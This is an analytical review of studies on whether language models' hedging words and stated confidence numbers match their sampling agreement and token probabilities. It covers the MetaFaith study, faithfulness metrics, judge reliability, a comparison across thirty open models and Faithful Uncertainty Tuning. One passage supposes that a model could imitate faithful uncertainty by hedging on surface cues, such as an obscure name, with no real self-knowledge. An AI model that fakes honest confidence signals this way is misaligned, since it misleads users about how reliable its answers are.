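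*MetaFaith* reports correlations between decisiveness and confidence that ranged from −0.22 to 0.65 across 16 models. Each point in these correlations is an average over a whole dataset, so they measure whether a model hedges more on datasets where its answers vary more. That is easier than hedging the right answers within a dataset, yet the correlations for 14 of the 16 models were not statistically significant.

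Larger models were only slightly more faithful than smaller ones from the same family. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues state that the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 and conclude that the models' wording is only weakly aligned with their confidence. But a model could get any score in that range by using the same wording every time, so these scores are as compatible with no alignment as with weak alignment.

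### How reliable is the judge?

Measuring faithfulness requires two judgments by a language model, and one is much more reliable than the other. The more reliable one is whether two short answers contradict each other, which is easy to check. In the 2024 study, the judge's agreement scores on 100 examples had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels. Liu and Cohan compared a newer judge with human annotators on 300 examples and found it was right 98% of the time.

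Decisiveness is harder to judge. Yona and colleagues (2024) inserted standard hedges into 100 answers and found that the judge's average score for each hedge generally agreed with human readings. But individual scores can vary widely even when their average is right. *MetaFaith* inserted hedges into 300 answers and compared the scores with how people rate each hedge. Scores from Yona and colleagues' set-up had a correlation of only 0.210 with the human ratings, while those from *MetaFaith*'s own set-up reached 0.665.

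The judge's errors could partly explain the weak relationship between wording and confidence in the 2024 plots. Even if a model's wording, as people read it, matched its confidence perfectly, a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.210 with people's readings would produce a correlation of only about 0.21 between wording and confidence, assuming its errors were unrelated to the model's confidence. The finding that models did not hedge at all under a plain prompt is more reliable, because the judge only has to detect whether a hedge is there.

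Newer models are not necessarily better judges of decisiveness. Liu and Cohan compared eight models on 800 longer texts that people had rated for decisiveness. Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.680, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.554. Even a perfect judge would have to give one number to wording that readers interpret differently. In the survey Liu and Cohan used, the middle half of readers placed "we believe" between 0.65 and 0.85.

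### The agreement behind each marker

Marker internal confidence is the average sampling agreement of the sentences with a given marker, and calculating it doesn't require estimating decisiveness. If it is 0.60 for "likely", the word means 0.60 for that model on that dataset, however people read it. Liu and Cohan examined whether these values stay the same on new questions and whether they differ between markers.

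The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and open models as small as 0.6 billion parameters, on 11 datasets. Reasoning was turned off, or set to the lowest level in models that didn't allow that. Models could use at most one marker per sentence, and only markers used at least ten times counted. Sentences with no hedge formed a separate class.

For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the values of four common words on four of the datasets were:

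| Marker | SimpleQA (hard facts) | PopQA (often obscure facts) | HaluEval (spotting false statements) | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

When Qwen3-32B wrote "likely", an average of 43% of its repeated answers contradicted the answer it had given on hard factual questions (SimpleQA), compared with only 4% on science questions (SciQ). Its answers varied much less when it wrote "possibly" on a science question than when it wrote "probably" on a hard factual one. A reader who took "likely" to mean 0.70 would overestimate the model's own confidence on SimpleQA and underestimate it on SciQ.

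Liu and Cohan tested how well such values transfer by calculating them on one set of questions and comparing them with the agreement of individual sentences on another. The average error over the 13 models was about 0.12 when both sets came from the same dataset and 0.20 when they came from different datasets. The last two columns below use the coefficient of variation, as in the study of marker accuracy.

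| Model | Error within a dataset | Error across datasets | Variation of one marker across datasets | Variation between markers within a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest errors, and its markers also differ very little from each other within a dataset. Small errors don't show that the markers are informative, because if a model repeats nearly all its answers, every marker will have a value close to 1 and the errors will be small whatever words it chooses. Liu and Cohan don't report the error from ignoring the markers and predicting the dataset's average agreement for every sentence, which would be a useful comparison.

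For 12 of the 13 models (all but Qwen3-32B), a single marker varied more between datasets than different markers did within one dataset, though the differences were often small. As with marker accuracy, the type of question is generally at least as informative as the choice of word about how much a model's answers vary.

Liu and Cohan conclude from the narrow spread that models struggle to distinguish markers by confidence. They reject the explanation that the models' confidence hardly varied, because the agreement of individual sentences generally ran from 0 to 1 within a dataset. But a few extreme sentences can produce that range. If 95% of sentences had an agreement near 1, most markers would have high values even if the model chose its words well.

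The instructions may also have narrowed the spread. They were to convey uncertainty by "precisely hedging your answer" and to "provide only your hedged answer", which could lead a model to hedge even when it had no uncertainty. For example, Qwen3-32B wrote that it is "likely" that carbonated drinks contain carbon dioxide, though none of the repeated answers contradicted this claim. Liu and Cohan suggest that models may use markers with high values automatically. A model that was not told to hedge every answer might use the same words more selectively.

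Some of the markers weren't expressions of confidence either. In one GPT-5 answer, the extraction picked out "often" from the claim that colder oceans are "often more hostile" to algae. The word describes how frequently something happens, not how sure the model is. Such cases seem uncommon, since a manual check of 300 extractions found a precision of 0.97.

### Does the order of the markers hold?

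The values could keep the same order even if they change from one dataset to the next. Liu and Cohan found a rank correlation of 0.68 or higher between datasets for 11 of the 13 models.

Much of this stability came from treating the absence of a hedge as a marker. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell for 11 models and rose for two, and the median dropped from 0.77 to 0.39.

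| Model | Rank correlation with unhedged sentences | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |

One class can strongly affect the rank correlation when two datasets share only a few markers. Suppose they share three hedges and the unhedged class. If the unhedged class ranks first in both datasets and the hedges are in random order, the average correlation is still 0.6. With nine hedges, it would be 0.27. A high correlation may therefore show only that a model's unhedged answers vary less than its hedged ones.

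Unhedged answers can vary more than hedged ones. On SciQ, GPT-5's unhedged sentences had an average agreement of 0.74, compared with 0.81 for those with "most likely".

Despite the drop, some of Qwen3-32B's hedges still seem to differ in strength. Liu and Cohan list its values for six common words on all 11 datasets, and "probably" and "likely" both rank above "might" and "possibly" on every dataset except SimpleQA. The correlation of 0.27 covers a wider set of markers, so the model may use familiar hedges more consistently than the rest. A reader could learn roughly which familiar hedges are stronger, but not a percentage for each word.

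### Should words follow the model's uncertainty or the facts?

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that the Rhône is longer than the Loire and gives that answer in all 20 samples. Its sampling agreement is 1, so "It is the Rhône" gets a perfect faithfulness score. "It is possibly the Rhône" scores only 0.4 if readers take "possibly" to mean a confidence of 0.4. But the second answer would be more useful to someone who wants to know which river is longer.

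Yona and colleagues imagine a model that was trained on conspiracy material and is very confident in a false claim. To be calibrated, it might have to write "I think so, but I'm really not sure", which would misrepresent how confident it is. They consider the confident response the honest one, even though it is wrong.

They also argue that calibration can require something a model can't do. If it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it can match its wording to its accuracy only by hedging every answer equally, which makes the hedges useless. Its own uncertainty, by contrast, is in principle always available to it. In 2026, Yona and colleagues developed this into a case for faithfulness as a practical goal, arguing that a model only has to detect that its confidence is 0.6 and choose a suitable hedge, whether or not 0.6 is accurate.

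Faithful hedging would also let a model give useful answers that it would otherwise withhold. If a model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers and 60% are right, avoiding errors means withholding the whole group, including the correct majority. Hedging them instead gives users the correct answers along with a warning. Confident errors would remain, and Yona and colleagues think only better knowledge can fix those.

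However, the example of the 60% group assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated. If only 20% of those answers were right, a hedge that readers understood as 60% would be faithful but misleading. How useful faithful wording is in practice therefore depends on how closely the agreement among sampled answers matches how often they are right, which faithfulness is not meant to measure.

Faithfulness also compares decisiveness, which concerns whether a claim is true, with sampling agreement, which concerns whether the model would repeat it. If users knew that confident wording signals only that the model would repeat its answer, as Yona and colleagues propose, they could act on that wording. But the measure assumes that readers take such wording as a sign that the claim is true.

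The two aims may conflict less often in practice than in the thought experiment. Liu and Cohan found that markers tended to have higher internal confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. The average correlation was 0.60 or more for eight of the 13 models, but only 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They suggest that a model might achieve both kinds of match by adjusting its wording to the difficulty of the task. However, the correlations compare whole datasets, so they don't show that the two aims would agree on individual answers.

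Yona and colleagues also discuss the objection that users prefer decisive answers. They reply that models can limit faithful hedging to the doubtful part of a response, such as a single date or line of code, and that they don't propose it for creative writing. They also consider the objection that better methods might yet find a reliable signal of truth inside models. They think the search is worthwhile but doubt that such a signal exists for every rare fact.

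They are more worried that a model could learn to imitate faithful uncertainty. For example, it might hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure person. Its answers to such questions would also vary more, so its wording would correlate with how often its sampled answers agree, even if it had no access to its own uncertainty. Repeated sampling alone can't distinguish that habit from real self-knowledge.

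## Stated confidence compared with token probabilities

Sampling twenty answers shows how often a model repeats itself, but takes twenty extra calls per question. Researchers can also compare a model's stated confidence with the token probabilities it computes while writing a single answer.

### From token probabilities to one score

On a multiple-choice question answered with a single letter, each option's probability usually comes from a softmax over the model's raw scores for the letters. The softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities add up to 1. If A, B, C and D have raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, and A gets a probability of 7.39/12.11 = 0.61.

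This calculation ignores every token that is not an option. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.06, B 0.02, and C and D 0.01 each, because the most likely next token was "The", the start of a sentence. Rescaling the four options' probabilities to sum to 1 still gives A 0.60.

Free-form answers usually have several tokens. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the chance of producing exactly that text is their product, 0.36. Products shrink as answers get longer, so most researchers use the geometric mean instead:

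token score = (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8)^(1/3) = 0.36^(1/3) = 0.71

The geometric mean removes the penalty for length but can hide a model's uncertainty. Often only the first token of a name is hard to predict. If a model gives that token a probability of 0.30 and the two tokens that complete the name 0.99 each, the product is 0.29 but the geometric mean is 0.66. The geometric mean is then more than twice the probability that the model would write that name.

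### Why the score is not the model's belief

Token probabilities measure how likely text is to come next, which depends on wording as well as knowledge. Suppose a model gives "the Loire" a probability of 0.5, "the River Loire" 0.4 and "the Rhône" 0.1. The answer "the Loire" scores only 0.5, although the two names for that river total 0.9. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) describes this as a general limit of token-level measures, which don't capture uncertainty about meaning.

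Semantic entropy addresses this problem. The experimenter samples several answers, uses another language model to group those with the same meaning, and adds up the probabilities in each group. If *P* is the probability of a group,

semantic entropy = −sum of *P* × log *P*

In the example, the groups have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.33. It would be 0.94 if each wording counted separately. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0, and one that splits evenly between two answers has 0.69, so higher values mean less confidence.

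Semantic entropy describes the question as a whole, so it is still 0.33 when the model writes "the Rhône", an answer it rarely gives. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) left such methods out of the large comparison in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* partly for this reason.

Another option is to measure the probability that a model gives to the word "True" after an answer, which Lin and colleagues distinguished from the probability of the answer itself. The probability of "True" is closer to a judgment about the facts, but it is still a probability of text and can be badly calibrated. A mismatch between a stated number and any of these scores therefore doesn't show which is wrong.

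### Certainty phrases in earlier models

Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, compared token probabilities with confidence phrases on five sets of multiple-choice questions. After the model answered, a second prompt repeated the question, the options and the answer, and attributed the answer to "a language model". The model then chose one of six phrases, from "very certain" to "very uncertain". The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlations between phrase and token probability across the five sets.

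| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3 trained on instructions and human feedback | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3 trained on instructions | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Zephyr-7B | −0.14 | 0.15 |
| Phi-2 | −0.05 | 0.07 |

GPT models with more training in following requests had higher correlations. The results for Zephyr and Phi-2, two small open models, are weaker evidence about confidence because these models often failed to choose a phrase. Phi-2 sometimes listed several phrases, and Zephyr sometimes explained the answer instead.

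Kumar and colleagues also replaced the phrases with a numeric scale for the GPT-3 version trained on human feedback. The correlation averaged 0.31 with numbers and 0.32 with phrases, so a fixed list of phrases seems to have worked much like a numeric scale for this model. The full prompt, which added the options and the third-person wording, also averaged 0.31. It did better than the phrases alone on three sets and worse on two, though Kumar and colleagues describe it as the most effective version.

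Some disagreements between phrase and probability are reasonable. For the question "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", GPT-4 chose "school" with a softmax token score of 0.99 but a phrase equivalent to only 0.20. School is clearly the best option on the list, yet nobody can know where an unspecified person met a friend. The token score measures how strongly the model prefers one option to the others, while the phrase can also express doubt about whether the answer is true.

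### Two words and a ceiling

In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) had four models, including ChatGPT and Llama-2-7B, answer factual questions and label each answer "certain" or "uncertain". The rank correlation between these words and the token score was between 0.13 and 0.38 across the eight combinations of model and question set. The researchers then sorted the answers into ten groups by token score and correlated the group averages. Six of the eight correlations rose to between 0.75 and 0.95. The averages show that "uncertain" is more common among answers with low token scores, but the word is a poor guide to the token score of any one answer.

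A choice between two words also limits how high the correlation can go. Suppose a model calls a share *s* of its answers "uncertain", and these are exactly the answers with the lowest token scores. The match is then as good as two words allow, but the rank correlation is only

√(3 × *s* × (1 − *s*))

Llama-2 labeled 19% of its Natural Questions answers "uncertain", which limited its correlation to a maximum of about 0.68. Its actual correlation of 0.24 is low even against that maximum, though less so than against a maximum of 1. Mistral-7B labeled 48% of its answers "uncertain", so its maximum was 0.87, which may partly explain its higher correlation of 0.37.

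Ni and colleagues concluded that token probabilities indicate what a model knows better than its words do. They counted an answer as uncertain if its token score fell below a threshold, which they set using a fifth of the questions and their correct answers. For Llama-2, this classification matched whether the answer was correct 73% of the time, compared with 45% for the model's own words.

A simple baseline for that comparison is to call every answer "uncertain", which would have been right 70% of the time for Llama-2 because it answered only 30% of the questions correctly. All four models' confidence words did worse than this rule, while their token scores did better by 2 to 10 points. For Llama-2, most of the apparent advantage of token probabilities therefore comes from a cut-off that reflects how often the model is wrong.

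### Thirty open models

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2026, with 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight tasks had fixed options, from judging grammar to answering MMLU exam questions, and two had free-form answers. The models wrote each answer with a confidence score from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues call this score "linguistic confidence", but it is a number, so the study doesn't test words such as "likely".

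On the tasks with fixed options, the correlation between stated confidence and token probability across individual answers averaged 0.135. With a correlation of that size, a linear fit on one measure would explain only about 2% of the variation in the other.

The correlation of 0.48 between the averages for each combination of task, model and prompt comes partly from pooling base and instruction-tuned models. The instruction-tuned models tended to have higher averages on both measures, which raises the pooled correlation. The correlation was 0.26 within base models and practically zero (−0.005) within instruction-tuned models.

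Stated confidence did not always match token probabilities better in newer models. The average correlation was 0.34 for Qwen2.5 and 0.22 for Qwen3. Zhang and colleagues link such changes to the spread of the stated scores. The standard deviation of these scores was 1.23 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and 0.71 for the Qwen3 base model of the same size.

They also report that the two measures tend to agree more closely on easier tasks, but the evidence is weak. The relationship was not statistically significant across the eight tasks (p = 0.49). It became significant (p = 0.04) only when they left out Ruin Names, in which the model has to spot a humorous misspelling of a film or artist's name. Accuracy on that task was low, but the two measures were fairly highly correlated, possibly because both depended on how familiar a spelling looked.

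### How bunched scores hide a relationship

Models tend to give most answers one of a few high scores, which limits how strongly the scores can correlate with anything else. If a model writes 10 for 95% of its answers and 9 for the rest, the formula for two words gives a maximum rank correlation of √(3 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.38, reached when the 9s go to the least probable 5% of answers. If the model writes 10 every time, the correlation is undefined.

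Token probabilities can also bunch together. In larger instruction-tuned models they are often close to 1, so the ranking depends on small differences, such as between 0.998 and 0.9999, which may mean little. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" because many different internal probabilities become the same score.

In their regression over 363 combinations, a wider spread of stated scores went with a higher correlation but also with a larger distance between the stated score and the token probability. The invented example below shows how this can happen by comparing two ways of stating confidence for the same four groups of 100 answers.

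| Group | Token probability | Narrow scores | Wide scores | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 70 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 30 |

The narrow scores are closer to the token probabilities, with an average distance of 0.05 compared with 0.275 for the wide scores. But the narrow scores don't vary, so they can't be used to tell which answers are more probable, while the wide scores correlate perfectly with the token probabilities. The wide scores are also perfectly calibrated here, and the narrow scores have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30.

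If 90 answers were correct in every group instead, the calibration results would reverse. The narrow scores would have an ECE of 0 and the wide ones 0.30. Distance and correlation would not change. A study that reports only one of these measures can therefore make either set of scores look better.

### The effect of instruction tuning

In this study, the stated numbers of instruction-tuned models correlated slightly better with token probability than those of base models but had a clearly worse ECE (0.287 against 0.191). They were also further from the token probability on average (0.271 against 0.241).

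Token probabilities were also worse calibrated in the instruction-tuned models, with an ECE of 0.286 against 0.13 to 0.14 in the base models. The instruction-tuned models gave their chosen answers an average probability of 0.875, compared with about 0.6 in the base models, but were not more accurate. Stated confidence that matched the instruction-tuned models' token probabilities would therefore still be badly overconfident.

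The prompts may explain part of the difference in stated confidence. Prompts for the base models included two worked examples with middling scores, either 5 and 6 or 4 and 5. The instruction-tuned models were given instructions in a system prompt, which showed the format with a single score of 2. Zhang and colleagues found that scores in the examples influence the scores a model writes, so the middling ones could have made the base models less overconfident.

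Tao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about further training. In the Qwen3 family, the instruction-tuned models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the base models, for both stated numbers and token probabilities. But that comparison covers only one family and one set of exam questions, MMLU-Pro, and the models reasoned briefly before answering. Tian and colleagues' earlier result for Llama-70B agrees with Zhang and colleagues. Instruction tuning can evidently help or harm, depending on the model and the test.

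On the two free-form tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, which they reversed so that higher values meant more confidence. They sampled five answers per question and averaged the stated scores. Over ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models, the correlation on TriviaQA averaged 0.40 for instruction-tuned models and 0.19 for base models. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, it averaged 0.08 for instruction-tuned models and −0.03 for base models.

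The worked examples in these prompts had random confidence scores. A base model that continued the pattern would write numbers unrelated to its answers, so the low correlations for base models may partly come from the prompt.

The printed formula for semantic entropy is also a rough approximation that gives every group of answers equal weight. For two groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives an entropy of 1.20, higher than the 0.69 for an even split. If the researchers' code follows this formula, a model that rarely gives a second answer would count as less confident than one that gives two answers equally often.

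### Same answer, different text before it

All these comparisons depend on where the experimenter reads the token probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how much this matters with five open instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, 20 settings in all. Each model wrote a short guess and the probability that it was right. The researchers then kept the guess, the stated probability and the verdict on correctness fixed, varied the text before the guess, and recalculated the guess's token score.

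| Text before the guess | Average token score | AUROC of token score |
|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question in the user's message, "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess, then "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability, then "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

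The stated number never changed, so its AUROC was 0.702 throughout. On average, it was better than the token score after a bare question and worse than the token score after the original prompt. The better signal changed between these two contexts in 13 of the 20 settings, and in 8 of those the difference between the signals was statistically clear in both contexts.

The token score's average ECE was nearly the same after the bare question (0.309) and the original prompt (0.308), but the errors were in opposite directions. The token score was usually below the model's accuracy after the bare question and always above it after the original prompt. Which signal had the lower ECE also changed in 8 settings.

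Most of the change in AUROC came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Adding the request for a probability to an otherwise complete prompt changed the AUROC by only 0.002. The short-guess instruction probably matters because chatbots often answer a plain question with a full sentence, which makes a bare name an improbable way to begin even when the model can reliably give the right answer. When the model is told to write only the name, the name's probability depends more on how strongly the model favors it over other names.

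The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in base models, with no consistent direction. It was also smaller when the models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter. There, the AUROC changed by 0.043 on average, and which signal was better never changed. The multiple-choice results of Kumar and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues may therefore be less sensitive to this problem, although one model, Qwen3.5-9B, shifted by more than 0.1 on both of its multiple-choice sets.

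Stated numbers also change with details that shouldn't matter. When Kim and Kang supplied the answer and asked only for a probability, the models rated TriviaQA's main form of a correct answer 11.4 points higher than another accepted form. Across all four question sets, they rated correct answers only 5.6 points higher than plausible wrong ones.

### Which signal is better?

Earlier studies differ on whether stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that stated confidence is better calibrated than raw token probabilities, but also that token-based methods generally give better-calibrated estimates than stated ones. Tian and colleagues' results support stated numbers, while Ni and colleagues' results support token probabilities.

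Kim and Kang's experiment makes both claims much narrower but doesn't refute either. A result such as "stated numbers are better" applies to a particular prompt, method of combining token probabilities, and measure. Tian and colleagues mostly compared stated numbers with the frequency of sampled answers, so their result is also about a different signal.

Papers often leave out necessary details about how the researchers obtained the model's probability signal. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 comparisons from 12 studies, and only 11 specified the text and position used. Six of these 11 used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and the other five used one that did. The review was not systematic, so it doesn't show how common each practice is.

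For a model that has to decide whether to give its own answer, they recommend reading the token score in the prompt that produced the answer. Token probabilities read this way seem to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found the same on multiple-choice questions with four models that answered without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o. The AUROC was 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities, 0.53 to 0.65 for a ten-step scale with labels, and 0.51 to 0.68 for numbers from 0 to 100.

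Kumaran then tested whether stated confidence measures something other than correctness. In a later step, Kumaran showed the model its answer again and had it either give the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence usually predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by as much as 0.26 in AUROC. Token probabilities mostly predicted both about equally well. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities explained, the remainder still predicted the choice but was hardly related to correctness.

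On this account, stated confidence reflects how likely a model is to keep an answer, which would explain why it correlates only weakly with token probability. But rating an answer and deciding whether to keep it both require the model to judge text it has already written, so the two tasks could share the same errors.

### Free wording

The phrases in these experiments came from fixed lists. Tao and colleagues studied freely worded hedges from 80 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3 and Gemini. A separate language model scored how much uncertainty each reply conveyed, and the researchers compared this hedging score, the stated number and the token score with the correct answers. The hedging score was the best calibrated overall and best separated right answers from wrong ones.

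This result favors words over token probabilities, but the token score was a weak baseline. It was the geometric mean of the token probabilities across the whole reply, including some brief reasoning. A reply could therefore score high because its explanation used predictable phrases, even if the choice of option was uncertain. The prompt also required a number and hedged wording together, so one could have influenced the other.

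Small models also often ignored the required format or left out any sign of uncertainty, and the judge tended to rate such replies as highly uncertain. Many of these replies were wrong, so the hedging score separated right from wrong answers well even though the models had not expressed doubt.

Tao and colleagues compared each signal with correctness but not with the other signals, so their results don't show whether an answer given with "probably" had a lower token probability than one given with "certainly". One could in principle test this with their data, since the words and the probabilities come from the same replies, but a fair test would need the probability of the answer alone.

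### When the model reasons first

Reasoning creates a different problem, because the text before the answer often contains the answer. If a model's reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a preregistered plan to test token probabilities and stated confidence against the correct answers, but the researchers found that the reasoning biased the token probabilities of the final choice.

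Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly on 6 of 10 attempts, and its reasoning always ends by naming the letter it chose. That letter may then get a token probability of 0.99 in the final answer on all ten attempts. That probability measures only how reliably the model copies its own conclusion. A stated confidence of 60% would be far from the token probability but would match the model's accuracy.

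The meaning of a stated confidence number depends on when the model writes it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a model will solve a problem, judged before it reasons, from the chance that a particular answer is right, judged afterwards. For example, the first might be 60%, while the second could be 90% after a careful solution or 20% after one with an obvious gap. The two numbers can therefore differ without being inconsistent.

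One way around the problem is to read the probabilities the model assigns to the digits in its stated confidence, as Merdjanovska and colleagues did. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies a similar method to reasoning models. The result isn't an independent check on the stated number, because both come from the same digits.

Closed models often can't be checked in any of these ways. Kumar and colleagues left out Google's PaLM 2 because they couldn't access its token probabilities, and Kim and Kang tested only open models, with no reasoning before the answer. The small correlations in this research therefore come mainly from open models that answered directly, and may not hold for the closed reasoning models that many people now use.

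## What changing prompts, training and internal activations shows

VOCAL changes only the values that researchers assign to a model's words. Other experiments change what the model writes by rewording the prompt, training the model further or altering its internal calculations. These experiments can help explain why a model's words don't match its confidence. If a short instruction improves the match, the model could probably already hedge better but didn't do so by default. If changing an internal signal alters the hedging but not the answers, the model probably produces hedges and answers at least partly separately.

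### Instructions about self-awareness

The prompting method in *MetaFaith* needs no access to a model's internals. The researchers used a master prompt to have a strong model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write three kinds of instructions for the model under test. The first asks the model to reflect on its confidence in intermediate "meta-thoughts". The second describes the model as an agent that is very good at judging its own thinking. The third adds examples of hedging language to this description, and it generally did best. The researchers generated 20 versions of each kind so that the results would not depend on one wording. The instructions go in the system prompt, and the question still comes with a simple request to express uncertainty.

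Across ten datasets, the description with hedging examples raised models' average cMFG by up to 0.30 over a plain prompt and up to 0.24 over the simple request alone. Accuracy hardly changed. On five of the models, twelve other techniques, such as worked examples and step-by-step instructions, beat the simple request by at most 0.08.

The researchers tested whether the language about self-awareness matters by removing it and keeping the hedging examples. The table shows cMFG on PopQA, with a range where results differed between the two models that wrote the instructions.

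| Model | Simple request | Hedging examples only | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The researchers conclude that the language about self-awareness is crucial, but the hedging examples alone produced between half and four fifths of the improvement. A model that worded every answer as "about even" would get a cMFG of 0.75, and none of the scores is higher than that, so the instructions may have raised the scores just by making the models hedge more.

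Human annotators preferred the resulting replies to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons, but this does not show that the hedges helped them work out which answers were right.

The researchers also report that two methods designed to improve calibration made wording much less faithful. One of them, which gives more weight to the more relevant tokens when it estimates uncertainty, had cMFG scores of 0.10 to 0.17. The minimum score with a full set of confidence bands is about 0.20, so these scores probably reflect a measurement problem and are weak evidence that better calibration harms faithfulness.

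Checking answers for correctness gives better evidence that prompting can produce informative hedges. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* compares a plain prompt with an instruction to hedge when uncertain. On SimpleQA, the instruction raised the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4's wording from 0.62 to 0.82, but GPT-5's only from 0.50 to 0.53. The researchers counted a refusal as zero confidence, so Claude may have improved partly by declining questions it would have got wrong. Even so, some models can evidently convey more about their uncertainty than they do by default.

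### Training a model on its own hedged answers

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model on more examples, can make the model hedge by default. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method that needs no answer key.

They first sample ten answers to each question from the model. A second model then checks how many of the other nine contradict each answer. Suppose seven answers name the Loire and three name the Rhône. Each Loire answer agrees with six of the other nine, which gives a sampling agreement of 0.67. Each Rhône answer agrees with two, which gives 0.22.

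Next, they choose a hedge from a table based on how people interpret hedges. Agreement between 0.55 and 0.70 gets "likely", and agreement between 0.20 and 0.30 gets "unlikely". The training data for this question therefore contains seven answers that call the Loire likely and three that call the Rhône unlikely. Because all ten answers stay in the data, the model should still name the Loire about 70% of the time and learn only which hedge goes with each answer.

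Eikema and colleagues tried two ways of adding the hedge, either having another language model work it into the sentence or putting a short statement such as "It is likely." after the answer. They trained three open models on 5,654 PopQA questions and tested them on 932 others. The table gives the models' cMFG.

| Model | Plain prompt | Request to hedge | Trained, hedge in sentence | Trained, hedge at end |
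|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The two OLMo models scored above 0.75 when the hedge was in the sentence. Wording unrelated to confidence could score that high only by chance. A better baseline uses how often OLMo 2 13B wrote each hedge, which Eikema and colleagues report. If those hedges were spread over the answers at random, the cMFG would be about 0.63, with each hedge given the middle of its range as its value. The trained model scored 0.78, well above that, so its hedges track how often its sampled answers agree.

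However, a hedge can match the agreement and still read strangely. OLMo 2 13B described 34% of its PopQA answers as "impossible" and another 20% as "almost impossible". The table assigns "impossible" to any agreement up to 0.10, so an answer that appears once in ten samples gets that word. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to be the director. A reader would probably take this to mean that Elsley did not direct the film, although he is the model's answer. "I'm not sure, but my best guess is Bryan Elsley" would be clearer.

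### Accuracy, other hedges and numbers

The trained versions of OLMo 2 13B were up to 3.6 points less accurate than the original model with a plain prompt. On Natural Questions, accuracy fell from 44.7% to 41.4% with the hedge in the sentence. The original model reached 48.0% when asked to hedge, so the drop is larger when measured against that prompt. The test counted a reply as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, even if the model called that answer impossible.

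Training hardly changed which answers the model gave. Eikema and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question before and after training. The mix of answers differed only slightly more than it did between two sets of samples from the original model.

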